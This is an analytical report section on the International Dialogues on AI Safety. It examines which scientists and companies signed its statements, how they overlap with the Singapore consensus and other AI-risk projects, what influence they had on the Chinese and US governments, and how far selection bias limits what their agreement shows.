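Yann LeCun is the most conspicuous person missing. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was chief AI scientist at Meta throughout the first four dialogues. He has often dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. But no account shows whether the organisers invited him, so there is no basis for saying he refused to attend or sign.

Nobody on the first four lists is identified as holding a post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Hinton had worked at Google but left in May 2023, ten months before signing his first IDAIS statement. The lists also show no posts at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot, four of China's best-known model developers. The only link to Baidu is Ya-Qin Zhang, its former president.

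Executives from some of the missing Chinese companies may have heard the proposals in person, since the organisers do not name most of the executives at the Beijing and Shanghai presentations. Kai-Fu Lee attended the Beijing presentation but is not on the list. The text was already finished by then, so his missing signature is not evidence of his opinion of it.

The Shanghai dialogue ended the day before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the conference as China's flagship AI event, with senior people from industry, universities and government, and an opening speech by Premier Li Qiang. Many executives were therefore probably in or near Shanghai that week, but Zhu was the only person from a Chinese model developer to sign.

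A company's absence from the IDAIS lists is poor evidence that its leaders reject the scientists' concerns, because leaders of some missing companies have publicly expressed the same concerns. Xiao, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, wrote in September 2026 that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had recently discussed artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao also quoted Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who wrote in July 2026 that the risks of artificial general intelligence required immediate action.

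The geographical gap is wider than the corporate one. The signatories worked in eight countries: China, the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore. The only employer outside these countries was Perset's, the OECD, an international body based in Paris. No scientist worked in India, Japan, South Korea, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The lists record employers, not nationalities, so they may understate the range of backgrounds.

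The dialogues have done little to follow Guest and colleagues' advice to include people from third countries. The two Singaporean signatories were the only ones from outside China and the West, and neither signed in Shanghai. This matters for proposals that need wide cooperation, such as an international body to coordinate red lines, because the countries that would have to join had almost no part in writing the proposals.

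### The comparison with Singapore

Staff from the missing Western companies attend other meetings with Chinese scientists. In April 2025, three months before the Shanghai dialogue, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic took part in a conference in Singapore on research priorities for AI safety. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries attended. Chinese researchers were among them, which evidently did not keep the Western company staff away.

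The Singapore group listed technical problems that researchers should work on to keep general AI systems under control, while the IDAIS signatories told governments and companies what to require or forbid. An employee can more easily support further research than a rule that might delay the employer's next product. Singapore was also convenient, because many of these researchers were already in the city that week for a major machine-learning conference.

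Even so, some company employees have supported binding limits. According to a news report reposted at thevergetoday.pages.dev, signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and Google DeepMind researcher Ian Goodfellow. The call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, which is similar to the demand made in Shanghai. The IDAIS organisers could therefore have found sympathisers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the published accounts do not show whether they tried.

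Singapore has since given industry a formal place in its process. It held a second meeting in May 2026, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). The steering committee included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western developers, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, alongside several IDAIS signatories. The Chinese technology company Huawei was among the contributors. By contrast, SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, and no company or industry association has co-hosted an IDAIS meeting. This makes it harder to dismiss the statements as industry lobbying, but it also leaves SAIF without an industry partner that could bring in the missing developers.

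## Do the signatories form a working scientific community?

Some of the signatories form a working scientific community. Of the 58 people who signed at least one of the first four statements, 36 also took part in at least one of five other joint projects on AI risk, and 13 took part in three or more. But many of their ties are older than the dialogues. The projects produced research agendas, reviews and appeals, and none reports an experiment that Chinese and Western signatories ran together.

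### The overlap with five other projects

The earliest of the five is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a policy paper first released in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. Two others are research agendas from the Singapore meetings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) is the first, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute published the second in 2026. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public appeal from September 2025. The fifth is the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the science for governments and makes no policy recommendations.

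The counts come from matching the 58 names IDAIS lists against each project's published names, in both Chinese and Western order. Employers helped confirm the matches where a project listed them. The London dialogue adds no names, because its only known signatories are the four conveners.

| Project | Date | IDAIS signatories | Their part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managing extreme AI risks* | October 2023 | 9 | Co-authors |
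| Singapore Consensus 2025 | April 2025 (meeting) | 19 | Co-authors |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | 22 | Signatories |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | February 2026 | 12 | Chair, writer, advisers, secretariat, reviewers |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | May 2026 (meeting) | 17 | Steering committee and contributors |

Two of the 19 matches for 2025, Xu Wei and Zeng Yi, are based on names alone because that author list gives no employers. Dropping these two matches would not change the total of 36, since both people also appear in other projects.

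Three people took part in all five projects: Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao, the fourth convener, missed only the first Singapore agenda. Song, Xue, Gleave and Hendrycks took part in four projects, and Hinton, Tegmark, Zeng, Tse and Ó hÉigeartaigh in three. Five of these 13 people work in China, so the repeated collaboration is international. Of the five signatories who worked for model developers, only Tang Jie of Zhipu took part in any of the projects, by signing the Global Call.

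Being named on the same project is stronger evidence of working together in some cases than in others. Signing the Global Call took little more than filling in a form, which the organisers then checked. For the International AI Safety Report, four of the 12 (Cuéllar, Gleave, Hendrycks and Ó hÉigeartaigh) were informal reviewers, which may have meant no more than commenting on a draft. The other eight had larger roles. Bengio chaired the report, Seger helped to write it, and Hinton, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers. Prud'homme worked in its secretariat at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists Zeng among its authors, apparently as a member of the panel that governments and international organisations nominated.

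The best evidence of a working relationship is the second Singapore agenda. IDAIS signatories held eight of the 14 seats on its steering committee, and Zhou Bowen, who attended the Shanghai dialogue without signing, held another. Staff from Tse's Concordia AI and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute worked in its secretariat alongside Singaporean officials. Organising a meeting and editing a long technical document together takes months, much longer than signing a statement.

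Yet even the 2025 agenda has only 19 signatories among its 86 authors, or about a fifth, counting those who signed an IDAIS statement later. The dialogues draw on a wider network of people who work on AI safety across borders, most of whom have never signed one of the statements.

### Which ties came first

If the dialogues had created this community, most of its ties should date from after October 2023. Several of the most important ones don't.

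In May 2023, five months before the Ditchley meeting, Hinton, Bengio, Song and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction. Zeng signed it too, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Zeng had also signed the Future of Life Institute's call in March 2023 for a pause in giant AI experiments. He had therefore signed public statements from the organisations of two later signatories, Hendrycks and Tegmark, before any of the three signed an IDAIS statement.

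The October 2023 paper is stronger evidence, because its authors had to agree on a whole argument. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a press release for the *Science* version, names eight IDAIS signatories among the authors: Hinton, Yao, Song, Russell, Xue, Gao Qiqi, Gillian Hadfield and Ya-Qin Zhang. Bengio, the lead author, is the ninth. The first version appeared within a week of the Ditchley meeting. A paper with some two dozen authors takes longer than a week to write, so the collaboration must have begun before the meeting. The paper and the Ditchley statement also share their most specific demand, that about a third of AI research budgets should go to safety.

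Three of the nine had not signed at Ditchley. Hinton and Xue first signed in Beijing and Gao in Shanghai, after they had written with the conveners, so in these cases the dialogues drew signatories from an existing group. Seven of the 13 people who appear in three or more projects co-wrote that paper.

The first Singapore agenda suggests that recruitment between IDAIS and the Singapore meeting went both ways. Of the 19 IDAIS signatories it lists, 15 had signed a statement before the April 2025 meeting. The other four, Hendrycks, Tse, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Xu, signed their first one in Shanghai three months later. The dialogues may have helped the 15 get to know one another, and the Singapore meeting may have led to invitations for the four, but the lists don't show whether either happened.

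Shared organisers explain part of the later overlap. Russell's centre, CHAI, was a partner in the Ditchley dialogue and also co-organised the Global Call, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). An organiser who invites the same contacts each time will produce overlapping lists of signatories, whether or not those people work together.

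The dialogues probably did more for ties between Chinese and Western participants than for ties within either group. Hinton and Bengio already knew each other before the Oxfordshire meeting. An invitation may have mattered much more to someone like Lu Chaochao, a research scientist in Shanghai who signed in Venice and then joined the first Singapore agenda. This is a guess from the order of events, and no participant has publicly confirmed it.

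### Influence on governments

The most direct claim of influence is still Ya-Qin Zhang's remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references". Zhang is well placed to know, but he gave no example and, as a convener, has a motive to think the series matters. The meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai show that the proposals reached people in power, but not what those people did with them.

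The ITU cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements in the footnotes of its 2025 governance report, and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines list the Beijing statement among the precedents for their appeal. Both citations are easy to verify, though the second is partly signatories citing themselves. Press coverage has been less accurate. Jin (2025) wrote in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that participants drew up the Shanghai statement during the World AI Conference, and called it the first global call to keep AI under human control. The dialogue had ended the day before the conference opened, and the Beijing signatories had made similar demands 16 months earlier.

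At the same conference, on 17 July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI quotes. Loss of control had been the main concern of the Shanghai signatories a year earlier.

Analysts disagree about how much to read into the phrase. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubted that China's leaders meant what AI safety researchers mean by alignment. China's government has long demanded "controllable" AI in policy documents, where the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change of posture and attributed it to the progress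 of Chinese models. As these models approach the frontier, Lu argued, China's leaders gain more from showing foreign audiences that they take those audiences' concerns seriously and share them. Lu gave the signatories of the Global Call as an example of such an audience. This links the speech to the dialogues indirectly at best, since only 22 of the more than 200 prominent people who signed the Call were IDAIS signatories, and Lu did not credit them with the wording.

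Chinese officials had also used similar language before the dialogues existed. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries should "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and keep the ability to press a stop button. Zeng briefed the council that month and warned of human extinction. The sequence fits a different explanation, that a few scientists were already advising the Chinese state and later joined the dialogues. Yao, Xue and Zeng are all among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI, so they have domestic channels that do not depend on IDAIS. MIRI compiled its memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it chose favourable quotations and left out contrary evidence.

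No published evidence shows that the International Dialogues caused the talks between the US and Chinese governments, or any other policy. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI as a topic of Xi's visit to the White House that September. The signatories had asked for both steps. But the former American officials in Chow's article valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, a motive unrelated to any statement by scientists.

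### Does agreement among invited people mean anything?

The main objection to the statements is selection bias. The organisers choose whom to invite, and people who think extreme AI risk is nonsense have little reason to spend three days drafting a text about it, so those who come are almost certain to agree. At least five signatories had publicly endorsed a warning about extinction before the first dialogue, so their signatures at Ditchley or in Beijing revealed little new about their opinions. Adding more names to an invitation-only list, however famous, would not show what AI researchers in general believe, which would take a survey of a random sample of them.

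This objection rules out using the statements to claim that "scientists agree" that AI could cause a catastrophe. It is weaker against the claim that a group of prominent Chinese and Western scientists could agree on particular measures, because people who share a fear of losing control of AI can still disagree about shutting models down, about inspections, or about which state would run those inspections.

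It is unclear how freely some of the signatories could sign or refuse. Guest and colleagues warn that Chinese participants may be close to their government. On human control of AI, the Shanghai statement largely matches the official Chinese demand for controllability that Arcesati describes, so Chinese signatories risked little by endorsing that point. Refusing might have been riskier, particularly for someone whose institute was hosting the meeting. Similarly, company employees can safely sign a text that matches their employer's public position, so their signatures on it are weak evidence of independent judgement. The second Singapore agenda states that its contributors speak as individuals, but this does not remove the pressure on them.

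There is some evidence that the Chinese signatories meant what they signed. Yao warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", a month before signing the Shanghai statement on deception. Zeng's warning to the Security Council was at least as strong as anything in the IDAIS texts. BAAI and Zhipu also endorsed the Global Call as organisations, whereas leaders of both had signed the Beijing statement only as individuals. The Call was easier to endorse, however, because it names no specific red lines that its supporters must accept.

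The best reply to the selection objection is that the organisers selected signatories for their concern about AI, but the signatories come from rival countries. If warnings of catastrophe were only a device for American companies to hold back competitors, Chinese scientists would have good reason to reject them, and the same is true in reverse. Gardels's comparison with the Pugwash conferences depends on a similar idea. In the DigiChina forum, Lu makes a similar point about governments, suggesting that the two countries may have more in common on AI safety than on most other subjects. Agreement between scientists from both countries is therefore useful to a diplomat looking for proposals that neither side will dismiss at once, though it doesn't show how many researchers in either country hold the same view.

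### Where the signatories disagree

The signatories do not agree on everything. Zhang Hongjiang, for example, preferred a smaller safety budget than the Beijing statement demanded. They also differ in how hopeful they sound. In an interview with Jin after the Shanghai dialogue, Yao said that AI could give people everywhere a better life as long as safety governance was done well. Zeng, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. These positions are compatible, since Yao was speaking about AI in general and Zeng about superintelligence. But Yao's concern could be met by better governance, while Zeng's is an argument for not building superintelligence yet.

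The signatories' organisations also differ on whether companies should keep building larger models. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the March 2023 call for a pause, which Zeng signed. Yet Tegmark signed in Shanghai alongside Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo of StepFun, whose companies train general AI models.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Tegmark also signed, is milder towards developers and proposes that red lines build on their voluntary commitments. Its organisers cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities, among several examples of red lines already in use. They also mention that Anthropic refused in early 2026 to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in an American defence contract. They add that these explanations may not reflect every signatory's opinion.

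IDAIS's summary of the Shanghai statement lists three demands, none of them for a pause. The signatories agreed that developers should test and monitor their most advanced models. They did not have to agree on whether a company that does this while continuing to build more powerful systems is acting safely.
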